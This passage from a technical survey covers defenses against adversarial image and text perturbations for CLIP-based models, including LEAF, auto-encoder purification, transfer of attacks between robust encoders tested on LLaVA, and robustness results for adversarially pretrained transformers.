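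LEAF also excludes edits that create new English words, because they can change a text's meaning. Changing one character turns "cat" into "car", and giving the two words similar embeddings would make the classes harder to separate, much as overlapping perturbation balls do for images. When training allowed edits that create new words, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%.

Systems that use CLIP's text encoder also benefited. In image search, two-character edits reduced the share of queries that returned the right image first from 49.1% to 30.7% for ordinary CLIP, and from 48.7% to 40.2% for the robust pair. With the robust text encoder, the image generator Stable Diffusion needed no retraining, and its images from edited prompts matched the original prompts better. LEAF can't help LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

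### Putting an auto-encoder in front of a frozen model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, leave the pretrained model unchanged and clean its inputs. An auto-encoder compresses each image into a vector z, reconstructs an image from z, and passes the reconstruction to the frozen model. The auto-encoder is trained to reconstruct images accurately, with an adversarial contrastive loss to keep z stable under attack. This training doesn't require access to the frozen model. Only a new last layer is trained on the downstream labels.

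Their theorem assumes that the downstream loss, as a function of z, has Lipschitz constant M_C. An attack then raises the average loss by at most

M_C · √(2 − 2τ(ln(M + 1) − L_con)),

where L_con is the adversarial contrastive loss, τ its temperature and M the number of negatives. The square root bounds the distance between the clean and attacked versions of z, provided that z has length 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.98, for example, they are 0.2 apart and the loss rises by at most 0.2 M_C.

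The guarantee still depends on the frozen model's unknown Lipschitz constant, even though training the auto-encoder does not involve that model. In the deployed system, z passes through the decoder, the frozen model and the last layer to produce a prediction, so M_C has to cover all three. Suppose the Lipschitz constants are 5 for the decoder, 3 for the frozen model, and 2 for the loss as a function of the frozen model's features. Their product is 30, and the bound on the increase in loss is 6, far above the loss of 2.3 from giving ten classes equal probability.

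Liu and colleagues prove a related result about auto-encoders trained only for accurate reconstruction. Such an auto-encoder can reproduce attacked images almost perfectly while the downstream loss stays high, because the tiny remaining error can still change the classifier's output a lot. The same can happen with their own method if z still changes a little. If z doesn't change at all, the prediction doesn't either, whatever the value of M_C. Liu and colleagues report that their method improves downstream robustness in experiments.

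### Sensitivities that robust encoders share

Robust encoders may fail on the same perturbations. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on LLaVA with one image encoder and tested them on LLaVA with another. One of the encoders was SimCLIP, which, like FARE, fine-tunes CLIP adversarially without labels. Before the attack, every version of LLaVA answered all 500 test questions correctly. The table gives the share that LLaVA got wrong under attack at 4/255.

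| Attack computed with | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Perturbations made with ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust versions, but between 6% and 12% of those made with one robust version worked on another. Perturbations made with FARE succeeded against SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, nearly matching the 12.8% success rate of a direct attack on SimCLIP. Keeping a robust encoder secret may therefore offer little protection if a similar one is public.

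Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training. They mapped which pixel values most affect the loss and found that the robust encoders' maps resemble one another but not ordinary CLIP's. The robust encoders respond mainly to parts of the image that carry meaning, while CLIP's sensitivity looks more like noise. The three robust encoders also started from the same CLIP model, which could add to their similarity, although CLIP's own perturbations hardly transferred. Adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures showed the same pattern more weakly, with an average transfer rate of 5.8%.

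The attack was deliberately simple, and its success rates are low even when it targets a model directly. It succeeds 35.0% of the time on ordinary CLIP, far less often than stronger attacks do. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA's score on similar questions fell to zero at the same radius. The table is therefore better evidence of which encoders share weaknesses than of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

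### A proved case of robustness carrying over

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks without further adversarial training in one simplified kind of transformer. These transformers learn a task from labelled examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. Their attention layers are linear, which makes the analysis tractable.

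Each task has two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means. All tasks share the same mean and covariance up to a random rotation. The transformer sees N clean examples of a new task and must classify an input that an attacker has perturbed in ℓ2. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times 1/√T + 1/N, with high probability. The theorem requires enough layers and an attack too small to cancel the class mean. Ordinary pretraining generally leaves a fixed gap, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

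A case with two independent features shows why. Let the features have means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The best classifier for clean inputs weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. It is 92% accurate on clean inputs, but an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.51 cuts its accuracy to about 1% because it relies heavily on the feature with the small mean. The best robust classifier adds a constant to each variance before dividing, and at this radius that constant is 1. The weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, and accuracy is 85% on clean inputs and 69% under attack. With adversarial pretraining, the transformer learns to apply this robust rule to every new task instead of the clean-input rule it learns from ordinary pretraining.

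Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by about 10 points.

This pretraining uses labelled tasks and a classification loss, with no positive pairs, so the theorem doesn't apply to contrastive encoders such as SimCLR or CLIP. The theorem's new tasks also differ from the old ones only in the rotation, whereas a CLIP user may choose classes that have little in common with the images used in adversarial training.
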